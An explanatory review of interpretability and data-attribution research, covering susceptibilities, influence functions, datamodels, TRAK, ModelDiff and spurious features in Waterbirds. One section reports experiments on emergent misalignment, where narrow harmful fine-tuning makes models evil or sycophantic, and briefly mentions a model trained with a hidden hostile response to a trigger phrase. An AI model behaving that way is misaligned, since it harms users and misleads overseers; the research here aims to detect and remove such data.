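Here α stands for one mode's list of contexts and β for one mode's list of continuations. The number s_αβ(xy) is the context's entry in the first list times the token's entry in the second, so it depends only on the data. The vector χ_αβ is the network's response to that combination of patterns, and it is the same for every token.

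The contexts "in order" and "in response" lead to similar continuations, so they have similar entries in each mode's list. When the next token is "to" in both cases, all the numbers s_αβ are therefore similar. The formula combines these numbers with the same network responses, so the two susceptibility vectors must be similar too. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore end up close together.

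The argument doesn't work in reverse, because the two vectors can coincide even when the tokens follow for different reasons. This can happen if the network has not learned the pattern that distinguishes the two cases, since its response to that pattern is then close to zero.

Weak modes may also have little effect on the measurements. Chen and Murfet prove that if a network's gradients barely depend on the weak modes, then sampling of this kind barely depends on them either. They give reasons to expect that condition to hold in practice but do not prove it. If it does hold, the method would tend to miss rare patterns, which may well be where a model's errors are concentrated.

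### 510 clusters in a small language model

Gordon and colleagues computed susceptibility vectors for 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile. They linked each vector to its 45 nearest neighbours and looked for groups with many internal links and few links to vectors outside the group. They found 510 such clusters in Pythia-14M.

The clusters often separate different uses of the same token. The asterisk falls into one set of clusters when it means multiplication and another when it marks emphasis. Opening and closing quotation marks are in separate clusters, as are the slash in a fraction and the slash in a date or web address. Other clusters group different tokens, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after the subject of a sentence, or letters used as variables after a multiplication sign.

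Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, described the clusters, and the researchers checked the descriptions by hand. They also examined 30 randomly chosen clusters more closely, and in most of them a single theme covered more than 90% of the examples. This is encouraging, but people are good at finding themes in lists, so it helps that the researchers also compared the clusters with the results of a different method.

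A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. People can interpret many of these features. Of the 510 clusters, 259 had a matching feature, meaning one that was unusually active on the cluster's tokens in at least 80% of the examples tested. Most of these matching features were active on fewer than 5% of tokens from other, randomly chosen clusters. No suitable autoencoder existed for Pythia-14M, so the features came from the larger Pythia-70M.

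This is fair evidence that the two methods find similar patterns, but a match can be loose. A feature active on every opening bracket would match a cluster of brackets in function calls and be inactive on most randomly chosen clusters, even if it didn't distinguish function calls from other uses of brackets. The half without a match are also hard to interpret, because the autoencoder allows several features per token while the clustering puts each token in at most one cluster.

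The team also tested whether the clusters depend on how they sampled the weights. When they instead added plain random noise to the trained weights, they found only 288 clusters, which were smaller and less varied. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer fell into separate clusters. The shape of the loss around the trained weights therefore seems to provide information that random noise does not.

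Tokens that shared one of the 510 clusters still tended to be neighbours when the vectors came from larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion weights, while random sets of tokens did not. But searching the larger models for clusters from scratch produced only 241 to 358, most of them patterns already found in the small model. The drop probably reflects the method, since one would expect a larger model to have learned more patterns. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling becomes harder with more weights and that distances between long vectors become less informative.

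None of this shows, as an ablation could, that a particular head uses a pattern. In their original work on a model with three million weights, Baker and colleagues found very little correlation between a token's susceptibilities and the change in its loss after ablation. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information, which may be right, but it also means that finding a large susceptibility can't replace ablating the head.

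*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) uses a related sampling method to choose parts of a model for ablation. All eight attention heads in the first layer ranked among the top 23 of 144 components by their response on artificial text. Replacing the output of all eight with zeros halved the model's score on that text, while replacing it with their average output for each position lowered the score by only 3.9%, and by 12.8% on natural text. The ranking identified heads that mattered, but the size of their effect depended heavily on the ablation method.

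### Changing the data to change a circuit

If susceptibilities predict how a network responds to a change in the data, it should be possible to work backwards from a desired response to the data that would produce it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, propose exactly this. Let dh be a list of small changes in the weight given to each token in the training data, let dμ be the resulting changes in the averages of the observables, and let χ be the matrix of susceptibilities. Leaving out a constant factor, the two relations are

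dμ = χ · dh

dh = χ⁺ · dμ

The first predicts the response to a change in the data. The second uses χ⁺, the pseudoinverse of χ, to find the smallest change in the data that should produce the desired response, or come as close to it as possible. Some responses may be impossible to produce by reweighting the available tokens.

Wang and Murfet tested this on the induction circuit, a well-studied mechanism for continuing repeated phrases. If a text has mentioned "the cat" and "the" comes up again, some heads find the earlier "the" and raise the probability of "cat". They rely on heads in an earlier layer that record which token came before each position.

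The model was a small transformer with two layers, 16 attention heads and about three million weights. The researchers decomposed its susceptibility matrix into patterns, each pairing a set of tokens with a set of heads. The second strongest pattern paired repeated phrases with the induction circuit, but not cleanly, because it contrasted repeated phrases with word endings and the circuit with the rest of the model.

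They then trained new models from scratch, weighting the loss on tokens at the repeated-phrase end of this pattern by zero, one (ordinary training), two or four, with four models for each weight. At zero, the induction circuit almost entirely failed to form. At two and four, it formed earlier than in ordinary training and became stronger. Models trained with a weight of one typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of four often had three.

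This is stronger evidence than a correlation because Wang and Murfet changed the training data and trained again. It shows that these tokens matter for the circuit. But one would expect the same result without any theory of susceptibilities, since a model that isn't rewarded for predicting repeated phrases is unlikely to learn to predict them. The experiment supports the claim that the method finds the right tokens more strongly than the claim that it outperforms searching the text for repeated phrases.

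The equations also hold only for very small changes, and quadrupling a token's weight is a large change. The effect in this experiment was in the predicted direction, but the equations could not be expected to give its exact size.

This method is closely related to influence functions, which estimate how a training example affects a particular prediction. The main difference is that Wang and Murfet aim at changes inside the network.

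### Months on a circle

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts from a simpler table, of how often pairs of words occur near each other, and takes the mathematics further. It uses these frequencies to explain an earlier finding that language models represent the months of the year on a circle. If you plot the activations for "January", "February" and so on along the two directions in which they vary most, the twelve months form a ring in calendar order.

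Their theory concerns word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of language model that gives each word a fixed list of numbers and learns only from how often words occur together. Write P_ij for the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P_i and P_j for the probabilities of the words on their own. The table has the entries

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i · P_j) / ( ½ · (P_ij + P_i · P_j) )

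An entry is zero if the two words occur together as often as expected by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often. Earlier work showed that word embeddings approximately learn the strongest modes of this table.

Karkada and colleagues noticed that how often two months occur together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. For example, January and February occur together about as often as June and July. This is called translation symmetry, because shifting both months by the same amount doesn't change how often they occur together.

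Four seasons are enough to see why this produces a circle. Suppose the table has 1.0 for a season with itself, 0.2 for neighbouring seasons and −0.4 for opposite ones. It then has these modes:

| Mode | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| First yearly wave | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Second yearly wave | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.4 |
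| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

The constant mode has the same value for every season, so it does not affect the shape. The two yearly waves are the strongest of the remaining modes. If you use them as coordinates, winter is at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order. With twelve months, the two waves become a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle a year. Weaker modes complete two or more cycles a year and add ripples.

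The same reasoning applies to things that do not repeat. The theory predicts that the years from 1700 to 2020 form an open curve instead of a ring. The names of American states occur together more often when the states are close on the map, so the theory predicts patterns that vary slowly across the country. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with two billion weights. In the word embeddings, the curve for the years had kinks at the two world wars. This is consistent with the theory, because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that the symmetry breaks down there.

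The circle also remains when the statistics that seem to produce it are removed. In a table of 625 million entries, Karkada and colleagues set the 144 entries for pairs of months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. Word embeddings made from the altered table still placed the months in a circle, in the right order.

The information came from the many other words whose use varies with the season. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to a table of the months was enough to recover the months' order, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not. In a simplified model of seasonal words, the strength of the yearly waves provably grows with the number of such words, so removing a fixed number of entries makes less difference when there are more of them.

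Deleting the training sentences that state a regularity most directly may do little to remove it if thousands of other words carry the same information. Wang and Murfet suppressed the induction circuit, but they did so by removing the weight from a large class of tokens throughout the training data.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry and measures how well it fits. For the months, a table that depends only on the distance between months accounts for 87% of the variation in the real table. The predicted positions of the months had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the real ones, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the names. Some of the fit comes from the method, because the researchers measured the strength of each wave in the same text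 and rotated the predictions to line up with the embeddings.

They also studied chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Two chords occur close together about as often if you shift both by the same interval or turn both upside down, which exchanges major and minor. From this, the theory predicts that the major and minor chords lie on interleaved circles, and the embeddings matched this with a similarity of 0.98. For stars and other celestial objects, the theory predicts the patterns that waves make on a sphere. Storan and colleagues found these patterns in the activations of five of the seven language models they examined. The study included a model with 123 billion weights, far larger than any that Gordon and colleagues tested.

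How often words occur together is also related to how a model stores facts. A model represents the relation between countries and their capitals linearly if a single matrix can turn its activations for any country into those for that country's capital. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that, at every stage of training, such linear representations are strongly correlated with how often the two terms, such as "France" and "Paris", occur together in the training data. The quality of the linear representation in a finished model can also help predict how often a term occurred in that data. These findings are correlations, and the study suggests building on them by changing the frequencies in training data.

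The proofs about circles apply to word embeddings, and their success with large language models has been observed but not yet explained. Unlike word embeddings, language models can use context. The word "May" is slightly out of place in word embeddings because it is also a verb, but given a helpful prompt, its representation in Gemma moves into place among the other months over successive layers.

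A circle in the activations does not by itself show that the model uses it, for the same reason that a successful probe does not. Karkada and colleagues cite other work in which language models use circular representations for arithmetic, such as finding the month five months after November. That work provides evidence of use for some tasks, but the evidence comes from studying the models' computation rather than the table of word pairs.

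### Predicting errors on new data

A susceptibility estimates how a network would change if its training data changed. When a finished model is applied to a different distribution, however, its weights stay the same. Using susceptibilities to predict its errors would therefore require evidence of a further link, which Gordon and colleagues do not test for. For example, models might make more mistakes on patterns to which their components respond weakly.

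The work on symmetry has a similar gap, because its table of word pairs describes what a model would have learned from pairs alone. Most English text about skiing probably comes from places where winter is in December, so the theory suggests that a model would link "ski" with "December" even in text about Australia, where the ski season is in the middle of the year. A large language model might easily avoid this mistake by using the context, but we can't tell from the table whether it would.

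Susceptibilities are also harder to compute for large models. Gordon and colleagues used 40 graphics processors at once for the 1.4-billion-weight model, and each run took up to five days. They acknowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated the method on the largest models.

Another experiment by Wang and Murfet comes closest to a test under distribution shift. They reweighted strings of parentheses to influence which of two rules new models would apply to strings unlike those in training. Both changes shifted the models towards the intended rule, but one lowered a measure of complexity it was meant to raise, perhaps because the change was too large for a first-order approximation to be accurate.

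## Tracing a prediction to the training examples behind it

Data attribution estimates how much a single prediction depends on each training example, whereas frequency tables and modes describe patterns across a whole dataset.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a new photograph of a cow on grass. Retraining it without part of the training set might change its confidence in that label, and which removals matter depends on what the classifier has learned. If it relies on the animal's shape, the prediction should depend on training photographs of cows in similar poses, whatever the background, whereas if it relies on the background, the prediction should depend on photographs of grass, including those with camels. A list of training examples, with a number for how much the prediction depends on each, is therefore another way to describe a regularity the classifier has learned.

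### Predicting the result of retraining

The direct way to get these numbers is to retrain many times on different parts of the training set, as Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did. Take one input x, such as a single test photograph, and write f(x; S′) for the output on x after training on a subset S′ of the training set. A datamodel is a function that predicts this output using only the information about which examples were in S′. Theirs is linear:

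f(x; S′) ≈ θ₀ + θ₁ · s₁ + θ₂ · s₂ + … + θ_n · s_n

Here s_i is 1 if example i was in S′ and 0 otherwise, and the coefficient θ_i is the estimated effect of including it. The output is the margin, the network's score for the right class minus its highest score for any wrong class. A negative margin means a wrong answer.

A toy case has three training photographs: A shows a cow on grass, B a cow on sand, and C a camel on grass. The input x is a new photograph of a cow on grass. Leave out θ₀, and suppose that training on each pair gives these margins:

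| Trained on | Margin on x | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | θ_A + θ_B = 3 |
| A and C | 1 | θ_A + θ_C = 1 |
| B and C | 0 | θ_B + θ_C = 0 |

The solution is θ_A = 2, θ_B = 1 and θ_C = −1. The datamodel predicts a margin of 2 after training on all three photographs and −1, a wrong answer, after training on C alone. You can check both predictions by training on those sets. The coefficients also suggest that the network uses the background. If it ignored the background, A and B should count about equally and C should count for little. Here A, the cow on grass, counts for more than B, the cow on sand, and C, the camel on grass, lowers the margin.

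Real datamodels have far more coefficients. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, so the datamodel for each test photograph has 50,000 coefficients. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks, each on a random half of the photographs, and used the same networks for every test photograph. They chose the coefficients that minimise

(1/m) · Σ (predicted margin − actual margin)² + λ · Σ |θ_i|

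where m is the number of networks. The second term penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero, on the assumption that a prediction doesn't depend on every training example. It matters a good deal, since 300,000 networks without the penalty gave worse predictions than 10,000 with it.

On new random halves, the predicted margins had a correlation of over 0.99 with the actual margins, which were averaged over 100 networks for each half. Pooling easy photographs with hard ones probably explains some of this correlation, but the relation also held for single photographs. Removing chosen sets of 10 to 1,280 examples was a harder test, because these sets are quite unlike random halves. The predicted and actual effects of removing them still had a rank correlation of 0.98.

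Many predictions depended on few training examples. For about half of the test photographs the researchers examined, removing 250 or fewer well-chosen training photographs was enough to make the networks wrong on average. For a fifth, removing fewer than 40 was enough. When they retrained the networks without the chosen photographs, the estimates held for over 90% of the 300 test photographs.

A datamodel describes the average behaviour of networks produced by applying a training procedure to a dataset. Individual networks can behave quite differently even if only their random starting weights differ. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) instead study a particular model and attribute its behaviour to whole stages of training, such as fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. They estimate how the model would have behaved without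 a given stage, and report that this can identify stages associated with spurious correlations.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

Training a large language model 300,000 times is infeasible, but influence functions, a technique from statistics, can estimate the effect of a training example from a single trained model.

Imagine giving training example z a little extra weight ε in the average loss. The trained weights w minimise the average loss, so its gradient there is zero. With the extra weight, the minimum moves slightly, and setting the new gradient to zero gives

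dw/dε = −H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, w)

The gradient ∇ℓ(z, w) shows how the loss on z changes with each weight. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, the other examples hold the weights in place and z moves them little. If φ(w) is the output of interest, the chain rule then gives the influence of z:

I(z) = −∇φ(w)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, w)

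Suppose a model has a single weight, with ∇φ = 3, H = 2 and ∇ℓ = −0.5. The influence is −3 × (−0.5) / 2 = 0.75. Removing z from a training set of 1,000 examples corresponds to ε = −1/1,000, so the estimated change in the output is −0.00075.

The derivation assumes a loss with a single minimum, which neural networks don't have. H is also far too large to invert exactly, because it has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers use approximations. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) interprets influence more modestly, as a measure of how the trained model responds to extra weight on an example rather than a direct prediction of the result of retraining. Susceptibilities measure a similar response in one part of a network.

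Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed a common test for attribution methods, the linear datamodeling score. The test draws 100 random halves of the training set and trains networks on each. For each test input, it ranks the halves by the sum of the method's numbers for the examples in them, and again by the networks' actual outputs. The score is the rank correlation between the two orders, averaged over test inputs, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Influence functions did poorly on this test for neural networks.

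TRAK, their own method, replaces the network with a simpler model for which a good formula exists. Close to the trained weights, a network's output is roughly a linear function of its weights. This approximation turns the problem into logistic regression, an old method for yes-or-no predictions, in which each example's gradient plays the part of the input. A random matrix then compresses each gradient from millions of numbers to a few thousand while roughly preserving how similar the gradients are to each other. If u(x) is the compressed gradient for the test input, u_i the one for training example i, and U the matrix of all the u_i, the score of example i is

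u(x)ᵀ · (UᵀU)⁻¹ · u_i · (1 − p_i)

where p_i is the probability that the network gives to the right answer on example i. An example that the network already gets right with near certainty therefore scores close to zero. Finally, TRAK averages over several networks trained on random subsets and sets the smallest scores to zero.

TRAK was about as accurate as datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation, but its accuracy was still modest. With 100 networks, it scored about 0.36 on CIFAR-10. Its values for individual examples had a correlation of only 0.26 with the datamodel coefficients, compared with 0.03 for influence functions.

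### Comparing two training procedures

A person can't understand what regularity a network has learned from a list of 50,000 coefficients alone. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses such lists to find features that a person can name, by comparing two training procedures that use the same training set. Matching coefficients in the two datamodels refer to the same training example, so the datamodels can be compared directly even if the networks have different designs.

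For each test photograph, they scale the two lists of coefficients to the same length, and then subtract from the first list the part that it shares with the second:

residual = θ⁽¹⁾ − [ (θ⁽¹⁾ · θ⁽²⁾) / (θ⁽²⁾ · θ⁽²⁾) ] · θ⁽²⁾

In the toy case, the first procedure gave (2, 1, −1). Suppose a second procedure, which ignores the background, gives (1, 1, 0). The fraction is 3/2, so the residual is (0.5, −0.5, −1). Scaling the lists first would shrink the residual without changing its direction. Both procedures rely on the two photographs of cows. Subtracting that shared part leaves mostly the first procedure's use of grass, with the cow on grass counting in favour of "cow" and the cow on sand and the camel on grass counting against it.

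The researchers then use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the residuals of all the test photographs vary most. For each direction, they look at the photographs closest to it and guess what feature those photographs share. To check the guess, they edit the feature into other photographs and measure how much the answers of each procedure's networks change.

One comparison was between networks trained with and without data augmentation, the common practice of randomly cropping and flipping training photographs. On a dataset of living things, augmentation raised accuracy from 81% to 89%. The method picked out a group of test photographs of spiders, all with a web in the background, which suggested that the networks trained with augmentation used webs to predict "spider". Shah and colleagues laid a faint web pattern over photographs in general. At 30% opacity, the pattern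 raised the probability of "spider" by an average of 11 percentage points for networks trained with augmentation and 1 point for those trained without it. Stronger patterns widened the gap. A pattern of yellow dots raised the probability of "salamander" by 14 points with augmentation and 2 points without it.

The edit is stronger evidence than the shared theme alone. It also yields the prediction that, on new data, the more accurate networks will be more likely to mistake another animal behind a web for a spider. But the experiment measured average confidence, not mistakes, and a web laid over a whole picture looks different from one in a real photograph.

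Another comparison used networks trained to tell landbirds from waterbirds. Some were trained from scratch, and others had first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The earlier training seems to have removed one spurious feature and added another. A small yellow patch raised the probability of "landbird" by 12 percentage points in the networks trained from scratch but lowered it in the ImageNet group. A human face in the background raised that probability by up to 4 points in the ImageNet group and had no significant effect in the networks trained from scratch.

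The method also found similar directions when the researchers used only test photographs on which both procedures gave the same answers, so it can detect a difference that the answers don't show. It cannot find what the two procedures share, because the subtraction would remove any feature, such as grass, that both relied on equally.

The main obstacle was the amount of computation, since each comparison needs two sets of datamodels. Park and colleagues repeated the data augmentation comparison with TRAK scores instead of datamodels, and found similar features with a hundredth of the computation.

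### Look-alikes and word matching

When people apply attribution to language models, the top-ranked training examples often share words with the prompt and little else. If attribution finds only such word overlap, an ordinary text search would find similar examples with much less computation.

Park and colleagues had this problem when they tried to trace facts to the documents that state them. BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, did much better than TRAK. Each method scored 1 for ranking a correct document first, 1/2 for ranking it second, and so on. BM25 averaged 0.77 and TRAK averaged 0.42.

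But when the researchers removed each method's top documents and retrained the model, the order reversed. Accuracy on the facts fell by 34% without TRAK's documents and by only 10% without BM25's. Even removing the documents that state the facts lowered accuracy by only 12%. A model may learn that someone from Korea is Korean partly from sentences of the same form, such as one calling a person from Bulgaria Bulgarian. So the document that best supports an answer isn't necessarily one the model learned it from. The test covered 50 questions and a fairly small model.

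Dai and colleagues tested the same objection on grammar in October 2026. They trained five language models, each with about 67 million weights, on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and looked at 15 grammatical phenomena. For one phenomenon, the model should assign a higher probability to "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" than to the same sentence ending in "herself". They set aside every sentence that contained the phenomenon being tested, then used influence functions to pick the 60,000 most influential sentences from the rest.

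For all 15 phenomena in all five models, retraining without these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. It also lowered accuracy more than removing the 60,000 best BM25 matches. Removing the sentences chosen for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points when the sentences removed were chosen for another phenomenon.

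This is good evidence against the claim that influence functions only find look-alikes, at least for small models. However, the largest drops were generally in phenomena that the models had not learned well. Dai and colleagues also divided each score by a measure of the sentence's gradient size, so that sentences with large gradients wouldn't dominate the ranking. Their result may not carry over to methods that skip this step.

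The objection that the methods disagree is harder to answer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models and five tasks. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's own activations, similarity in meaning as measured by a separate model, or shared words. Rankings based on gradients had a negligible correlation with those based on similarity in meaning. Even within the gradient family, rankings that used the curvature matrix H barely correlated with the simpler ones that didn't.

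The methods agreed more when Schoenegger and Roth compared only two training documents at a time, testing whether one method's scores could predict which document another method would rank higher. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods from the same family, and it rarely exceeded 65% for methods from different families. Schoenegger and Roth also examined some cases by hand and found that BM25 often matched documents because they shared a standard prompt template, not because they trained the model to behave similarly.

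Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models to find out which ranking was right, and they suggest that the families capture different kinds of influence. A list of influential examples from one method is therefore a hypothesis about why a model behaves as it does, and the way to test it is to remove those examples and retrain the model.

### Attributing a trait instead of an answer

Part of the look-alike problem may come from starting with a single answer. An engineer who wants to know why a model flatters its users has to pick one flattering answer, and attribution will then also pick up on that answer's topic and wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start from a direction in the model's activations, found with a probe or a sparse autoencoder, that stands for the trait in general. If v is the direction and a(x) the activations on a test input x, the activation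 of the trait is v · a(x). Concept Influence puts this number in place of the output φ in the formula for influence functions:

I_v(z) = −∇( v · a(x) )ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, w)

Two simplifications make this much cheaper. The first ignores the curvature of the loss, and the second ignores how the activations depend on the weights. What remains is a measure of whether training on z would push the activations along v. Projection difference, a method from earlier work, estimates that push as

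v · [ a(training answer) − a(model's own answer) ]

where both answers are to the same prompt. The vector filter leaves out the second term. Suppose that a training answer has a value of 5 along a direction for "evil". If the model's own answer has a value of 1, the projection difference is 4. If the model's own answer has a value of 4.8, the difference is 0.2, because the model already answers that way and has little to learn from the example. The vector filter gives 5 in both cases.

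| Method | Starts from | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | One or more answers | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | A direction, with gradients | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | A direction and the model's own answers | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | A direction only | 57 seconds |

The times for the first two leave out the work of approximating H⁻¹, which is slow for large models.

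Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on harmful data about one narrow subject makes a model behave badly on other subjects. They used two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, code with security holes, and wrong solutions to school math problems. Half of each dataset was harmful and half harmless. Another language model then rated the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for evil and for sycophancy, which is flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

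Each method ranked the training examples by how much they should strengthen the trait. The researchers then fine-tuned again, either without the top-ranked examples or on those examples alone. In Qwen, removing the top examples substantially lowered the evil score on all four datasets, and Concept Influence did best on each. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make the model more evil than training on the whole mixture. With the insecure code, the evil score was close to 1 after training on everything and about ten times higher after training on only the top-ranked examples.

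The methods that need little compute did well when the harmful data resembled the test conversations, as the opinions and the medical advice did. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes. The ranking of the methods also depended on the trait and the model. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference did best on the opinions and the medical advice. In Llama, the vector filter worked well, and ordinary influence functions did worse than the methods that start from a direction.

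One test question was about how to take revenge, and the model's answer recommended a weapon but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence, which uses the direction, traced it to examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, mostly from the harmful half of the data.

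Real training data contain much less harmful material. Kowal and colleagues also fine-tuned an older model, Qwen2-7B, on conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% were toxic. This raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score with an evil score of 0.8, the best result of any method. These experiments compared only attribution methods, so they don't show whether having a language model read the data and flag harmful answers would work as well.

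### Scores computed before training

Projection difference and the vector filter need only the model from before fine-tuning, so an engineer can use them to check a dataset for problems before training on it. Fitting a datamodel, by contrast, requires training on the data many times.

The forecasts were least reliable for data whose harmful effects are hard to anticipate, where forecasts would be most useful. The vector filter sometimes failed on wrong answers to school mathematics problems, which are less obvious than bad medical advice as something that could make a model harmful. The gradient-based methods worked better on such seemingly unrelated subjects, but Kowal and colleagues computed the scores for these methods after training, from answers that the fine-tuned model had written.

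A ranking also doesn't show how much the model will change. The same insecure code that made Qwen slightly evil had no such effect on Llama. And someone has to choose the trait in advance. In a small experiment, Kowal and colleagues avoided choosing one by using features that appeared only after a model had learned a hidden hostile response to a trigger phrase. These features identified the responsible training examples very accurately, but finding the features required a model that had already trained on the data.

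*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, a November 2026 position paper by Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, gives a more general reason for caution. An example that helped a model learn something may be useless to it later, and an example that had no effect early on may become useful once the model has learned the basics. Evidence that an example mattered in the past is therefore not evidence about what it will do in the next round of training.

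In earlier work, researchers tried to make a language model less toxic by deleting the training documents with the highest influence on toxicity. Deleting the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. This approach failed partly because the scores for whole documents mixed up toxic passages with common words and odd tokens in harmless text, a problem nobody could have detected from the ranking alone. When the researchers instead scored single tokens and discouraged the model from learning the toxic ones, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

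When the inputs shift, a datamodel's coefficients are more useful for deciding which training photographs to remove, or what kind to add, than for predicting failure. An engineer who computes a datamodel for a photograph of a cow on a beach might find large negative coefficients on photographs of camels on sand, but anyone who has the photograph can see whether the classifier fails by running the classifier on it. ModelDiff comes closer to predicting failure because it ends with a named feature, such as a spider web, which an engineer can look for in untested photographs.

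## Image classifiers that rely on the background

Researchers found the spider webs only after comparing two sets of trained networks. Researchers can also add a spurious feature to the training data themselves, so they know exactly how strong it is. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues did this with the backgrounds of bird photographs. Their dataset, Waterbirds, has become a standard test of whether a classifier relies on the object or on its surroundings.

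### Ducks in a bamboo forest

Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset for training a classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They started with photographs in which each bird was outlined. They counted seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new background of either water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

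| Group | Training images | Answer from the background alone |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | right |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | wrong |

The four sizes come from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, which swaps the sizes for waterbirds and landbirds. The table instead follows Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset and report 56 waterbirds on land.

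A classifier that reads only the background gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images right, or 95%. It gets all 240 mismatched images wrong. The average hardly shows this, because it weights each group by its size:

average accuracy = Σ (group's share of the data) · (accuracy on the group)

Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training data, so a classifier that gets every one of them wrong loses only 1.2 percentage points. Worst-group accuracy ignores the sizes:

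worst-group accuracy = lowest accuracy on any group

Each group is one combination of label and spurious feature. For the classifier that reads only the background, worst-group accuracy is 0%.

In the test set, by contrast, half of each type of bird is on water and half on land, so that the rare groups have enough images to measure. A classifier that used only the background would be right 50% of the time on this set. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set when they report average accuracy, so their averages apply to new images with the training set's mix of backgrounds.

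After one pass through the Waterbirds training images, a network already trained on ImageNet scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, close to what the background alone would give. After 300 passes, it scored 97.3% and 60.0%. By then it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so it had probably memorised some of the exceptions without learning what they had in common.

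Their remedy was to change what training minimises. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss on whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over w: the highest average loss on any group

Group DRO had little effect by itself on some datasets, since a network that fits every training image has almost no loss on any group. It worked much better when something kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly. When training was limited to a single pass through Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 6.7% to 86.0% and lowered average accuracy by less than a point. But it requires someone to record the background of every training image.

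### Three definitions of a spurious feature

The background in Waterbirds is spurious by any common definition. In less artificial examples, a feature can be spurious under one definition but not another, and some definitions are more useful than others for predicting errors.

One definition compares the training data with the data in use. Barsbey and colleagues suppose that the input x splits into two parts, x_c and x_s, such that for a given label y

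P_train(x_c | y) = P_use(x_c | y)

P_train(x_s | y) ≠ P_use(x_s | y)

The first part is the core feature and the second is the spurious one. In Waterbirds, a waterbird has the same feathers and bill in the training and test sets, but the probability that it is on water falls from 95% in training to 50% in testing. By this definition, nobody can tell from the training data alone whether a feature is spurious. If people only used the classifier on pictures with the same mix of backgrounds as the training set, the background would not count as spurious.

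Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a much stricter view of tasks that require understanding language. They argue that no single simple feature, such as the presence of one word, should give any information about the label. With two labels, that means

P(y | x_i) = 0.5 for every feature x_i

In film reviews, the word "amazing" goes with praise, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. Gardner and colleagues count any such correlation as spurious, and they test for it by counting. If a word occurs in n examples and a share p of these have a given label, the test statistic is

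z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

A word that occurs in 100 reviews, 80% of them positive, has a z of 6, and so does a word that occurs in 10,000 reviews, 53% of them positive. The test therefore picks up weak correlations in common words that a ranking by percentage of positive reviews would miss.

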